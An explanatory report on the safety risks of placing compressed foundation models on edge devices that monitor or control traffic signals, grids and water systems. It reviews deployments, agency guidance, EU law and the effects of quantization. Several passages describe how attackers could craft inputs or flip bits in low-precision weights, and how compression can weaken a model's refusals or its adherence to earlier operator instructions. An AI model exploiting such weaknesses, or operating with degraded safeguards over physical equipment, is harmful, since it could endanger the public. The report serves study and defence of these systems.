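# Safety risks of running large pretrained models on edge devices in traffic, energy and water systems

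## What runs at the edge of roads, grids and water networks

Traffic signals, electricity networks and water systems depend on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as signals, breakers, pumps and valves. NIST, the US standards institute, counts a system as operational technology if it detects or causes a direct change in the physical world, or manages devices that do. This definition includes the controller that starts a pump but not the computer that stores water bills. Most of this equipment runs on conventional controllers, which follow fixed, engineered rules or equations. For example, a signal plan gives the main road forty seconds of green, a relay opens a breaker when the current passes a set value, and a pump starts when the water in a tank falls below a set level.

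Over the past few years, companies and laboratories have begun to put foundation models near these controllers. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. They normally run in data centres, but some can now be compressed to fit on edge devices. An edge device is a computer with limited memory, power and cooling, placed at or near the equipment it serves, for instance in a roadside signal cabinet or inside an electricity meter. A chatbot's mistake in an office usually produces only bad text, whereas the same mistake in a signal cabinet may reach the traffic lights through a single connection.

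### The layers of operational technology

Engineers commonly use the Purdue Model to sort an industrial site's devices and networks into levels, from sensors at the bottom to business offices at the top. The table follows *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance that the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) issued with seven partner agencies in December 2025. The middle column adds examples from the three sectors.

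| Level | Examples on roads, grids and water networks | AI uses listed by CISA and ASD's ACSC |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Cameras and signal lamps; voltage sensors and breakers; flow meters, pumps and valves | Source of data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Signal controller; protective relay; the programmable controller in a pumping station | Lightweight predictive models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
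| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens for one corridor, substation or treatment process | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Central records of operating data; maintenance planning | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, planning, corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for workflow; analysis of exported plant data |

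The agencies say that predictive models typically run at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. A language model in a signal cabinet therefore runs about three levels lower than usual, next to the controllers.

Operators often keep a buffer zone between Levels 3 and 4. LMU's *Purdue Model* (2026), a set of lecture notes on plant security, gives typical firewall rules for it. The rules allow copies of the plant's records out to named machines and software patches in from a server inside the zone, but they block every connection that the business side tries to open into the plant. A model on an edge device may already be on the plant side of this boundary, which a model in a distant data centre has to work across to influence equipment.

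The levels fit a treatment plant better than they fit equipment on a street. A smart meter with a capable computer inside, for example, combines a Level 0 sensor and potentially a Level 1 controller in one enclosure. It is fixed to the wall of a private house and connects wirelessly to the utility. Much of the hardware described below is similarly hard to assign to a single level.

### From the sensor to the equipment

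A sensor produces a reading, a model turns the reading into an output, a controller turns the output into a command, and a piece of equipment carries out the command.

At an intersection, for example, a camera might send a frame to a model in a roadside cabinet, which returns a line of text saying that a lorry has stalled in the left-turn lane and the queue behind it is growing. If the city has connected the model's output to the signal controller, the controller may lengthen the green for the other lanes. Otherwise, the text goes to a screen in the traffic centre, where a person decides what to do.

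In a house with solar panels and a battery, the meter measures voltage and current. A model forecasts the household's demand and the panels' output for the coming hours, and an optimisation program uses the forecast to calculate when the battery should charge. The battery then receives an instruction without anyone having read the measurements, the forecast or the instruction itself.

Hatzivasilis, Ioannidis and Hamon describe a smart irrigation system in *ERCIM News*, a European computing research magazine. Sensors monitor soil and weather, AI-based logic calculates how much water the ground needs, and valves open or close automatically. An open valve wets the soil that the sensor measures next, so a wrong output alters the model's later input. Hatzivasilis and colleagues complain that developers test many such systems mainly for predictive accuracy and give little attention to how they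 behave when a component fails or somebody interferes. An accuracy score compares outputs with known answers one at a time, so it does not show whether errors are building up through this feedback loop.

The damage a bad output can do depends heavily on what is between the model and the equipment. There might be nothing, a person at a screen, or a conventional controller that accepts only settings within fixed limits.

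### Types of model and the jobs they do

A language model takes in and produces text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Developers usually build some randomness into the choice of each token, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out, so the same input can produce different answers. By contrast, engineers can test a relay or a signal plan on the assumption that the same conditions will produce the same response. Operators can reduce a model's randomness, but that does not make the repeated answer correct.

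A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. NVIDIA, a chip maker whose boards are common in this field, describes it as two connected parts. A vision component cuts the image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, and a language model then processes those numbers together with the words of the question. An operator can ask the model about things nobody trained a dedicated detector to find, such as a mattress on the road.

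Developers pretrain a time-series foundation model on many numerical series. The model then forecasts a new series, such as the hourly demand on a particular electrical transformer, with little or no further training.

Utilities have also used small predictive models for years, each built for one task on one type of data. A typical one classifies the shape of an electrical waveform as normal or faulty. Hatzivasilis and colleagues make the usual argument for foundation models, which is that a model trained for one task struggles to combine soil probes, satellite images and weather forecasts, whereas a foundation model learns general patterns that users can adapt to a new region or purpose. But foundation models are larger, and their range of possible outputs is much wider than that of a fault classifier, which can be wrong only by choosing the wrong label from its list.

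Any of these models may describe a scene, forecast a quantity, or choose an action. A false description misleads whoever relies on it. A bad forecast puts wrong numbers into a calculation that may otherwise be correct, and the resulting command looks normal. A badly chosen action goes to the equipment unless something stops it.

A model's type does not fully determine its job. NVIDIA notes that open language models, including small ones, are now commonly trained for function calling, which means they can produce a structured request that other software executes. Whether such a model only describes a traffic queue or also requests a longer green light depends largely on how an engineer connects it to other software, and the model itself may not need to change.

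### The memory budget

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training has set, and the device must hold them in memory to run it at any useful speed. The space they need follows from simple arithmetic:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly release models with 16 bits per weight. At that precision, a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by data-centre standards, takes up 7 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 14 billion bytes, or 14 GB.

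The Jetson Orin Nano, the smallest current series in NVIDIA's Orin line of embedded computers, cannot hold that. NVIDIA lists 8 GB of memory for the larger version and 4 GB for the smaller, on a module of about 70 by 45 millimetres that draws between 7 and 25 watts. Even on the larger version, the weights can use only part of the memory. The operating system and the software that handles the camera or meter readings also use some, and the model needs working space that grows with the length of its input.

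Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values, which takes fewer bits to store. At 8 bits per weight, the 7-billion-weight model takes 7 GB and leaves only about 1 GB of the 8 GB board for everything else. A common 4-bit format uses about 4.5 bits per weight, because small groups of weights also share a stored scaling factor. The model then takes 7 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 3.9 GB, which leaves roughly half of the 8 GB board free but almost nothing on the 4 GB version.

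NVIDIA advertises the 8 GB board as able to run models of up to about 8 billion weights. This is true of compressed models, but at 16 bits a model of that size would need 16 GB, twice what the board has. NVIDIA's published speeds for language models come from 4-bit versions.

An operator can avoid heavy compression by choosing a smaller model or buying a bigger board. A model with one billion weights takes only 2 GB at 16 bits, but it is usually less knowledgeable and less capable. The Jetson AGX Orin comes with up to 64 GB of memory, enough for the 14 GB model uncompressed, but the 64 GB module draws up to 60 watts, and that heat is hard to remove from a sealed cabinet in the sun. NVIDIA cut the price of its smaller Orin Nano developer kit to $249 when it relaunched the kit with faster settings, and an operator equipping thousands of sites has a strong reason to choose cheaper hardware.

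So the model in the cabinet often differs slightly from the one its developer released. The name and architecture are the same, but nearly all of the weights have changed slightly, and tests on the 16-bit original did not cover the changed weights.

### What is deployed, demonstrated or proposed

Publicly described systems fall into two fairly distinct groups. In the first, software on the device can send commands to equipment. This software appears to consist of forecasting and optimisation programs, and the descriptions name no foundation model. In the second, the device runs a known foundation model, which describes what a camera sees. None of the electricity or traffic systems below is a documented case of a foundation model on an edge device commanding public equipment in the field. Most of this evidence comes from vendors' own press releases and product notes, which are more reliable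 on whether a system exists than on how well it works.

Electricity is furthest along because of its smart meters. T&D World's *AMI 2.0 Evolution* reports a market analysis in which a new generation of meters, many of them able to run software locally, makes up roughly 5% of the smart meters installed in the United States. The meter maker Itron had delivered over 13 million devices with some local intelligence worldwide by March 2025, when it announced plans to integrate the Jetson Orin Nano, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Itron to bring NVIDIA-powered AI to the grid edge*. The Jetson hardware would be an addition to that existing base of devices.

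A year later, Itron (2026) announced that the two companies had demonstrated the combination. A Jetson computer processed waveform data from an Itron device locally and looked for anomalies that might indicate a fault or a wildfire risk. In the announcement, Itron describes detection and classification, which are typical tasks for small predictive models, and does not mention a foundation model or control of equipment. It says the purpose is to give utilities better awareness and faster decisions. A missed fault could still matter a great deal, since a crew or a control room may act on the absence of an alert.

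Fault detection of this sort does not need a Jetson. In February 2026 POWER, a trade magazine, carried a vendor's account of Sense, a company whose fault-detection software runs inside modern smart meters without extra hardware. The software detects arcing, downed lines and worn equipment from the electrical signal and alerts the utility, so here too the task is narrow and the output goes to people. Sense reports that utility pilots revealed developing faults caused by vegetation.

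Utilidata, a grid technology company, goes further towards control. St. John's 2025 article *Can AI chips make the grid smarter?* reported that its Karman module is a modified Jetson Orin Nano. The company's first pilots, in 2022, put NVIDIA chips in devices that attach to existing meters, and a 2024 deal with the manufacturer Aclara called for building the module into the meter itself. Latitude Media's *Aclara joins Nvidia and Utilidata in bringing AI to the smart meter* reported that several thousand attachable units were due to be deployed that year, and that three utilities had won federal awards partly to fund more than 150,000 units. Both figures are plans, not counts of installed devices. When St. John wrote, the US administration had frozen some federal energy funding and threatened to end it, although Utilidata's chief executive had not been told that the company's projects were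 affected.

Utilidata (2025) tested Karman's control of equipment in a trial with the research institute EPRI and the utility Southern California Edison. The module forecast a home's demand and solar output, calculated a schedule, and sent its own commands to cut back solar generation and to charge or discharge batteries. It overrode fixed schedules and sent no data to the cloud. The trial is good evidence that the module can turn readings into commands without a person involved. Utilidata also reports a 12.5% lower electricity cost and a 27% lower peak demand. Because the home was simulated and EPRI's software generated the load data, the trial is weak evidence about how a real house would fare, for example one with a failing sensor or an unusual occupant.

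Utilidata names no foundation model in Karman, and forecasting and optimisation can run on much smaller programs. St. John reports that the chief executive compared Karman's learning from grid data to the way language models train on text, but that analogy is about training and doesn't show that Karman contains a foundation model. The forecasting step is still an obvious place to put a time-series foundation model, and the chain of commands behind it would already be in place. Utilidata's *AI data center to receive 50% capacity boost with AI power orchestration* (2026) announces Karman's deployment beyond the meter, to manage power in a cloud provider's data centres.

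On roads, by contrast, foundation models are clearly present, but they are used only for reporting. Intel's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a sample application for an intersection, first released in April 2026, in which tracking software counts vehicles and a vision-language model is used to explain why traffic has built up. The software measures traffic density over a 15-second sliding window and treats heavy traffic as sustained after 3 seconds. The model's standard instructions direct it to consider weather and accidents as causes. Intel has validated two compressed models for this application, one with about a billion weights stored at 4 bits each and another with weights stored at 8 bits.

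Intel does not describe any connection between the application and a signal controller, but the application could still affect traffic. Intel designed it to work with a route-planning agent in the cloud that gathers reports from many intersections, so a false report of an accident might divert drivers even if no signal changed. In June 2026 Intel also added an option to force the model's answer into a fixed, machine-readable format, which makes it easier for other software to use the answer before a person reads it. In the same notes, Intel reports that the display shows a vehicle count of zero on certain Intel processors. The cause is a fault in the vehicle-counting software, not an attack or a subtle flaw in the model, and an operator who trusted the display would think the road was empty.

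Researchers connected with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, work at the edge for a different reason, which is that network connections on remote roads come and go. In *Edge AI-Enhanced Traffic Monitoring and Anomaly Detection Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Peruski, Saroj and colleagues (2025) adapted open language models to handle video frames, compressed the result and put it on an NVIDIA IGX Orin, an industrial edge computer. The device turns live video into short descriptions, which need far less bandwidth than the video. The foundation model only describes what it is shown and does not act, and they left tests in realistic environments to future work. If only the text leaves the site, the person receiving it cannot readily check it against the video. This safety problem is hard to avoid because the system is meant for places where the connection is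 poor.

Some traffic products that use such models do not run at the edge in this sense. The Smart City Blueprint in NVIDIA's *Quickstart Guide* also watches intersections, but its standard configuration uses three data-centre or workstation graphics processors for up to 30 camera streams. Its vision-language model reviews collision alerts raised by conventional vision software and confirms or rejects them. This spares operators some false alarms, but it can also cause them to miss a real crash if the model wrongly rejects an alert. Rejected alerts remain available under a filter, but operators can catch the mistake there only if they check.

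Unlike at meters and intersections, no foundation model has been documented at a pumping station or treatment works, though undocumented ones may exist. Itron sells to water utilities as well as electric ones, but its Jetson demonstration concerned the grid. The nearest case is the irrigation system of Hatzivasilis and colleagues, where the AI component's output opens and closes valves. They present it as an example of what foundation models could bring to water management, but they name no model, and the "AI-based logic" that controls the valves could as easily be a small program trained on soil moisture.

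## Four views on where large models belong

No documented deployment yet uses a foundation model on an edge device to control public equipment. The debate over whether to do so therefore rests mostly on surveys, security analysis and experience with other software, with few measurements from real roads, grids or water networks.

Two of the four views concern where large models should run, and the other two concern how much authority they should have. One group of researchers wants general models on edge devices, while another warns that putting them there adds risks. Nine security agencies say that language models should not make safety decisions, wherever they run. A more permissive view lets a model advise a conventional controller, which makes the final decision. Someone can hold a view on both location and authority, and the agencies' guidance supports both positions on authority.

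### General models should run at the edge

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) make this case most fully in *Towards Edge General Intelligence via Large Language Models*, which describes three stages towards their goal of "edge general intelligence". A device with narrow intelligence does one job, such as spotting unusual activity on a computer network. A device with broad intelligence combines several jobs in one field, such as monitoring traffic flow, detecting congestion and controlling signals. A device with general intelligence, which they present as a future goal, would handle a wide range of tasks at or above human level.

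They mainly argue that general models adapt to new tasks without retraining. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a language model can recognise that a factory worker and a motorcyclist without helmets are both breaking safety rules, and nobody has to collect separate examples for each. This matters most for rare events, because operators have few examples for training a dedicated detector.

In *Toward Edge General Intelligence with Multiple-Large Language Model (Multi-LLM)*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to roads. They say that fixed signal rules cannot adapt when a road closes without warning, whereas a language model could. They propose a language model at each intersection to time its signals, and a coordinating model above them to detect city-wide congestion and reroute traffic.

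They also argue that local models keep working when the network fails. In their plan for the electricity grid, one model compares odd voltage readings with recent weather while another examines drone photographs of a transformer for damage. These models would run at substations, in control centres and on the drones, so critical functions could continue if the cloud connection dropped. The argument is somewhat persuasive for a grid, because a storm that brings down a power line may also cut the communications link.

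Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, describe language models running inside smart meters, substations and regional control centres, where they detect faults and recommend adjustments to field engineers. If there is also a central model, it handles forecasts for the whole grid and responses to rare events. This division of work is in tension with the argument about adaptation, because it leaves unusual cases to the central model.

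Local processing also reduces the amount of data sent over the network. Chen and colleagues estimate that an hour of 1080p video takes up 2.25 to 3.6 GB, or about 5 to 8 megabits per second for each camera. A thousand cameras streaming to a data centre would need a continuous 5 to 8 gigabits per second. Sending short descriptions instead, as the Oak Ridge device does, avoids this load and keeps recordings of passers-by on site. Meter readings, which can reveal when a household is at home, can also stay on site if they are processed locally.

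Running models on edge devices may also limit the damage from a breach. Chen and colleagues call a central server a single point of failure, because an attacker who gets into it may reach every connected device's data and disrupt service for all of them. Bos and Sawyer make a similar argument in *Rethinking Security for Edge AI*. Bos, a cryptographer, and Sawyer, a product marketing manager, work at NXP, a chip maker that sells processors for edge devices and so has a commercial interest in the question. They say that an attack on a single edge system usually has a limited scope, while a successful attack on a cloud service can do much greater damage overall. They favour edge systems that operators isolate from outside networks or connect only through strictly controlled gateways. Their argument depends on this isolation, because an attacker who can move from one meter to the next can reach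 more than one house.

All of these authors see drawbacks to running models at the edge. Chen and colleagues compare a central design, a fully decentralised design and a hybrid with small models on the devices and a large one in the cloud. They find the central design cheapest to build and extend, and they concede that operators of a decentralised design would struggle to enforce the same policies on every device. They also accept that small models are less capable. In 2024 they judged that models with as few as 1.1 billion weights could converse fluently and answer questions that need no complex reasoning. A model of that size would fit on the cheapest boards, but it falls far short of general intelligence as they define it.

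Liu and colleagues are among the strongest advocates of edge general intelligence, but their survey promoting it also lists the dangers at length. For example, an attacker's text might pass from one model to the next, or a model with access to physical devices might trigger an unintended action. Their remedy is "zero trust", which means every device, model and message has to prove its identity and permissions each time, even inside the operator's own network. So they expect edge general intelligence to need much stricter security than operators use now.

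### Edge placement adds risk

Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024) made an early version of the opposing case in *SoK*, a survey of the security and safety of AI on edge devices. They accept that central AI services are a bottleneck and a single point of failure, and that they require customers to hand over data. But when a model moves out of the data centre, its operator loses things it previously took for granted.

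Data centres have standard machines, whereas edge devices vary in hardware, software and connection. Wingarz and colleagues say that this variation makes it hardly possible to guarantee how an application will run. The operator of a central system can also monitor its behaviour, its results and everyone who accesses it, while edge devices have much weaker protection against attack and manipulation. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, repeat these concerns and add that devices in public places are open to tampering and may go unpatched for long periods.

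Wingarz and colleagues also point to divided responsibility. They distinguish the provider that creates a model, the operator that hosts it and the user who relies on its answers, and note that these roles blur at the edge. A vendor might train the model that runs in a signal cabinet, while the city owns the cabinet and a contractor maintains it. When a new road layout makes the model less accurate, all three have to agree on who checks for the problem and who supplies the update. Wingarz and colleagues consider maintenance significantly harder in a decentralised system for reasons like this, particularly when different devices run different models.

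Most of these concerns apply to any software at the edge, including a small fault classifier. In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) add one that is specific to large models. The methods developers have to use to make a language model small and fast enough for an edge device can also make it less secure, a problem they call the security-efficiency paradox. They also criticise the cloud for leaks of company data, for delay and for making customers depend on an outside provider.

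Huang and colleagues describe three limits, or "walls", that force developers to use these methods. The memory wall is that the model's weights do not fit in memory. The quadratic wall comes from attention, the part of a language model that relates each token of the input to the others. The work this takes grows roughly with the square of the input's length, so doubling a log of meter readings from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises the number of token pairs from 1 million to 4 million. The compute wall is the processing and energy needed to produce an answer one token at a time.

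Quantization is the usual way past the memory wall. Huang and colleagues write the operation in roughly this form:

stored value = clip(round(weight ÷ S) + Z, lowest, highest)

Here S is the size of one step, Z is an offset, and "clip" moves any result outside the permitted range to the nearest end of it. If S is 0.1 and Z is zero, weights of 0.06 and 0.14 both become 1, which the device reads back as 0.1, so the difference of 0.08 between them is lost. A weight of 0.16 becomes 2, or 0.2, so its distance from the 0.14 weight grows from 0.02 to 0.1.

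Each of these errors is small, and in normal use they mostly cancel out. Huang and colleagues argue that an attacker can alter the input so that the errors grow from layer to layer until the answer changes. They also argue that low-precision weights are easier to sabotage in the hardware. When a weight has only four bits, flipping one can halve its value or reverse its sign, whereas flipping a bit in the fractional part of a 32-bit number barely changes it.

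Another risk is that pruning, which removes weights or whole parts of a model, might make the model refuse harmful requests less often. Developers commonly remove the weights closest to zero, or those that contribute least to predicting ordinary text. Safety training is a small part of a model's total training, so the weights behind its refusals can look unimportant by either measure. The pruned model might still write as fluently as before, so a developer who tested only its fluency and accuracy would not notice the change in refusals.

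Developers also prune the attention mechanism to save memory on long inputs. Huang and colleagues say this can make a model give more weight to recent text and less to earlier instructions. In a traffic cabinet, those instructions might include the operator's standing rule never to shorten a pedestrian crossing time.

They also discuss splitting a model between an edge device and another machine, and adapting a model on site with local data. Splitting a model means sending its intermediate results over a network, and someone who intercepts them may be able to reconstruct the original input. Adapting a model can leak the local data and gradually move the model away from the behaviour its developer tested. All of this is inferred from how the methods work, and measurements of compressed models are needed to show how far it holds in practice.

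Huang and colleagues want operators to consider security when choosing a model for edge devices, but do not conclude that operators should avoid running models there. They propose a score that weighs accuracy, privacy and resistance to jailbreaks (inputs written to make a model ignore its limits) against energy, memory and delay. An operator would first rule out the models that cannot fit the hardware, then use the score to choose among the rest. A buyer who looked only at memory and speed could easily pick a model that compression had damaged.

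### Language models should not make safety decisions

The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology focuses more on what a model decides than on where it runs. CISA and ASD's ACSC issued it in partnership with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber security bodies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary.

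On reliability, the agencies state that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They use "safety" to mean physical safety, which involves preventing injury, damage to equipment and harm to the environment. They give the control of dams, wastewater plants and vehicle traffic as examples of systems that can hurt people.

The agencies' immediate reason is that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that a language model can fabricate a plausible but false answer. A near-ban based on possible unreliability makes sense if a model must be shown to be reliable before it is used. Engineers normally expect evidence that a protective device works before they install it, and the agencies say that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

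Other risks on the agencies' list support the same conclusion, because they remain whether the model runs in a data centre or a cabinet. It can be hard to work out why a model produced an output, which makes faults slower to diagnose and decisions difficult to audit. False alarms distract operators and may lead them to make mistakes. Operators who rely on a model may overlook a danger it misses, and over time they may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. The agencies also warn that AI can tie actions more closely together, so that one failure sets off others.

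The agencies still see many uses for AI. Those they list for each level of a plant, from anomaly detection beside the equipment to workflow tools in the business office, mostly involve warning and recommending. But for local controllers, they also list lightweight predictive models that help maintain a known safe state, which is surely a safety function. So they seem to object to using language models and similarly unpredictable systems for safety functions, but not to using any model trained on data.

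A fictional case in the guidance suggests what the agencies consider reasonable. A company wants to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. It requires false alarms to be rare and data traffic to stay below 80% of network capacity, and it will count the project a success if downtime falls by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The risk the agencies name is replacing parts too early, which wastes money but endangers nobody. Even here, they advise the company to check first whether an established technology would do the job.

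The agencies' guidance does not state a preference between edge and cloud. Some of the advice could suggest a preference for the edge. The agencies tell operators to ask whether a vendor's product can work on the premises or without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud, and they warn that AI in cloud-based control systems may add security risks and delay. Some of their other advice points the opposite way. They prefer designs in which the plant pushes selected data outwards and the AI system has no standing connection back in, which suits a model outside the plant. A model in a signal cabinet or pumping station is already inside, so the operator has to control it by other means.

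### How EU law treats safety components

The European Union also regulates by function, though it does not tell operators not to use language models for safety. Its AI Act of 2024 classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including systems intended as safety components in the running of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, groups the requirements for suppliers and users of high-risk systems as governance, documentation, testing and monitoring. The class depends on what a system is for, so moving the system between the edge and the cloud does not change it.

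These duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers originally set them for August 2026 but postponed them in amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new date for uses on the Act's own high-risk list is 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe, and The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it* names critical infrastructure among the areas affected. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because the technical standards and the national bodies meant to assess compliance were late.

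The same amendments narrow the meaning of "safety component", which may matter more in the long run than the date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) states in its recitals that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not have a safety function.

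The provider of a model that adjusts signal timings to shorten queues could describe its purpose as performance optimisation. The provider would then have a good argument that the high-risk duties do not apply, even if a bad timing could strand pedestrians in the road. The nine agencies would probably view the product differently, because they define safety by what can happen to people and equipment. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding, so regulators and courts may still draw the line elsewhere.

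Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported while the amendments were still under negotiation that systems already on the market before the new deadline would be exempt unless someone significantly changed them. Systems for public authorities would have to comply in 2030 in any case. That rule might cover a city's traffic department but not a private electricity company. The critics Soares interviewed expect some companies to hurry products to market before the deadline. Equipment in cabinets and meters often stays in place for many years, so the exemption could last a long time.

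### A model may advise a controller that keeps the final say

One view is that a model barred from making safety decisions may still propose actions, with a conventional controller or a person deciding whether to carry them out. Writers on edge general intelligence sometimes come close to this, as when Liu and colleagues describe models in meters and substations that recommend adjustments to engineers. The clearest support for this view is in various parts of the nine agencies' guidance.

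The agencies tell operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved. They want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual operation. Operators should set thresholds for that switch in advance, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the model's outputs. They should also plan how to bypass or replace the model, and treat its failure as a new way the whole plant can fail.

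A water tank shows why this appeals to engineers. Suppose a conventional controller keeps the level between two and four metres. A model uses the weather forecast to predict heavy demand in the evening and proposes starting the pump at noon. The controller accepts the proposal but still stops the pump at four metres, as it would if the model proposed running the pump all night. If the model outputs nonsense or nothing, the controller returns to its usual rule. The utility benefits from the forecast, and its engineers can test the controller thoroughly without having to predict what the model will output.

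This division of labour is attractive because the model interprets messy information that fixed rules can't easily handle, such as a weather bulletin or a camera image, while the controller enforces a few limits that engineers understand and can check. Supporters can accept that the model will sometimes be wrong, and can even use a compressed or poorly understood one, provided that the limits hold.

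Who has the final say depends on how much time a decision allows. For slow decisions, the agencies suggest putting a model's recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes, so that a person reviews each one. They also want staff to check outputs against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading or a machine's sound and vibration. People cannot review every traffic signal change this way. The agencies warn that when AI influences control directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and they recommend safety thresholds and independent sensor readings that trigger human intervention.

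Final control has to rest with something that does not share the model's weaknesses, such as a pressure switch or a fixed limit on signal timing. In the grid proposal of Luo and colleagues, a language model at a substation might use a second one on a drone to confirm a fault before raising the alarm. This can catch some errors, but the two models may have been trained on similar data and make the same mistake. The agencies suggest that as operators gain experience, software that detects more sophisticated anomalies can replace fixed thresholds. If that software is itself a learned model, the line between adviser and controller becomes less clear.

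### Where the views part

Different evidence could weaken each of these positions. The table lists the main questions and the position that each answer would weaken most.

| Question | If yes, this view loses | If no, this view loses |
|---|---|---|
| Does compression make a model less safe? | General models at the edge, since small boards require compression | Edge placement adds risk, which loses its one argument specific to large models |
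| Can false or altered readings steer a model easily? | General models at the edge, if narrow models and fixed rules are harder to fool | No safety decisions, which loses one reason for distrust |
| Do large models cope with changed conditions better than narrow models or fixed rules? | No safety decisions, since a ban would give up a real benefit | General models at the edge, which loses its main reason |
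| Can several devices cause harm together while each stays within its limits? | Advice only, because each controller checks only its own equipment | No safety decisions, which loses part of its case for a strict ban |
| Can a small device answer in time for the job? | Edge placement adds risk, if the cloud is too slow for the same job | General models at the edge, at least for fast decisions |
| Can one attack or one bad update reach a whole fleet? | General models at the edge, which loses the claim that breaches stay small | Edge placement adds risk, which loses much of its case about protection |
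| Can an independent check stop the model's dangerous outputs? | No safety decisions, which has less left to prevent | Advice only, which depends on the check |

Some of these answers depend on what the operator would use instead of an edge model. Compression counts against the edge only if the operator would otherwise run a larger, uncompressed model in a data centre. If the alternative is an ordinary signal plan with no model, the cloud is irrelevant, and the question is whether the model improves on the plan enough to justify any added risk. Moving the model to a data centre does not prevent false readings, because the camera or flow meter stays in the field. Someone who holds a misleading sign in front of a traffic camera sends the same picture to the model whether it runs in the cabinet or in the cloud.

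The disagreement over safety decisions is partly about definitions, and experiments alone will not settle it. An operator might consider a longer green light a matter of convenience, unless it delays an ambulance on the side road. Under the agencies' approach, the possible injury matters in deciding whether this is a safety decision, whereas under the EU's recital the first consideration is what the provider intended the system to do.

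## Does compressing a model make it less safe?

Compression makes some chat models refuse fewer harmful requests and others refuse more, and two compressed copies of the same model can behave differently. This matters for the dispute over edge devices because operators usually have to compress a model to run it on a small board. But nearly all the evidence comes from chat tests. A brief search found no study of whether a compressed language model keeps to pressure, voltage or signal limits as well as the original.

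### How quantization changes a weight

With the offset Z left at zero, the formula for 4-bit quantization is:

stored value = clip(round(weight ÷ S), −8, 7)

weight used by the device = stored value × S

Four bits can represent 16 values, here the whole numbers from −8 to 7. The software first chooses a step size S for a small group of weights, often 32 or 64 of them. If the largest weight in the group is 0.35, a natural choice is S = 0.35 ÷ 7 = 0.05. A weight of 0.12 in that group then goes through these steps:

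1. Scale: 0.12 ÷ 0.05 = 2.4.
2. Round: 2.4 becomes 2.
3. Clip: 2 is between −8 and 7, so it stays 2.

When the model runs, the device multiplies 2 by 0.05 and uses 0.10. The rounding error is −0.02.

Clipping matters when the software chooses a smaller step. With S = 0.04, the weight of 0.12 becomes exactly 3, so it has no rounding error. But 0.35 ÷ 0.04 is 8.75, which rounds to 9 and clips to 7, so the device reads the largest weight back as 0.28. This error of 0.07 is larger than the one the smaller step removed from the 0.12 weight.

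Quantization tools make such choices differently. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, applies the formula directly. The widely used methods AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose stored values that keep the model's outputs close to the original's. The program llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, has its own formats, such as Q4_K_M, where the digit gives the approximate number of bits. A build is a copy made with one tool and one group of settings. Two 4-bit builds of the same model contain different rounding errors.

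The simplest form of pruning sets a chosen share of the weights to zero, starting with those closest to zero. It usually saves much less memory than 4-bit quantization. Removing 20% of the weights would shrink a 14 GB model to 11.2 GB at best. That is still too large for an 8 GB board, so an edge developer would have to quantize the model as well.

### Why safety training might suffer first

One hypothesis is that compression damages refusals before it damages general ability. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* that quantization methods have an incomplete goal because they minimise the numerical difference between the outputs of the original and compressed models without giving extra weight to safety. Safety training changes a model's predictions strongly in only a few places, such as the start of a reply, where "I cannot" has to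 become more likely than "Sure". An error that hardly affects an average over ordinary text might reverse that choice.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) similarly suggests that lower precision could do the most damage to the weights that filter harmful content.

Wee and colleagues found some support for the hypothesis when they tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on SafetyBench, a collection of questions about safety. Fine-tuning had raised the model's score from 50.3 to 62.6. Compressing the model with a good 4-bit method then lowered the score to 57.5, undoing about two fifths of the gain. The average over 11 general tasks fell less, from 68.0 to 65.3. However, the compressed models also stored their intermediate results in 4 bits, which is harsher than compressing the weights alone, and answering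 questions about safety is different from refusing a request. Cruder methods ruined general ability and safety together, so compression does not always damage safety first.

### Builds that pass a quality check but refuse less

Developers often check a compressed model's quality and assume that compression has not made it less safe. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on 51 pairs of model and format. The six models had about 1 to 7 billion weights, a realistic range for edge devices. Six pairs were baselines, the least compressed version of each model, and the other 45 were compressed builds.

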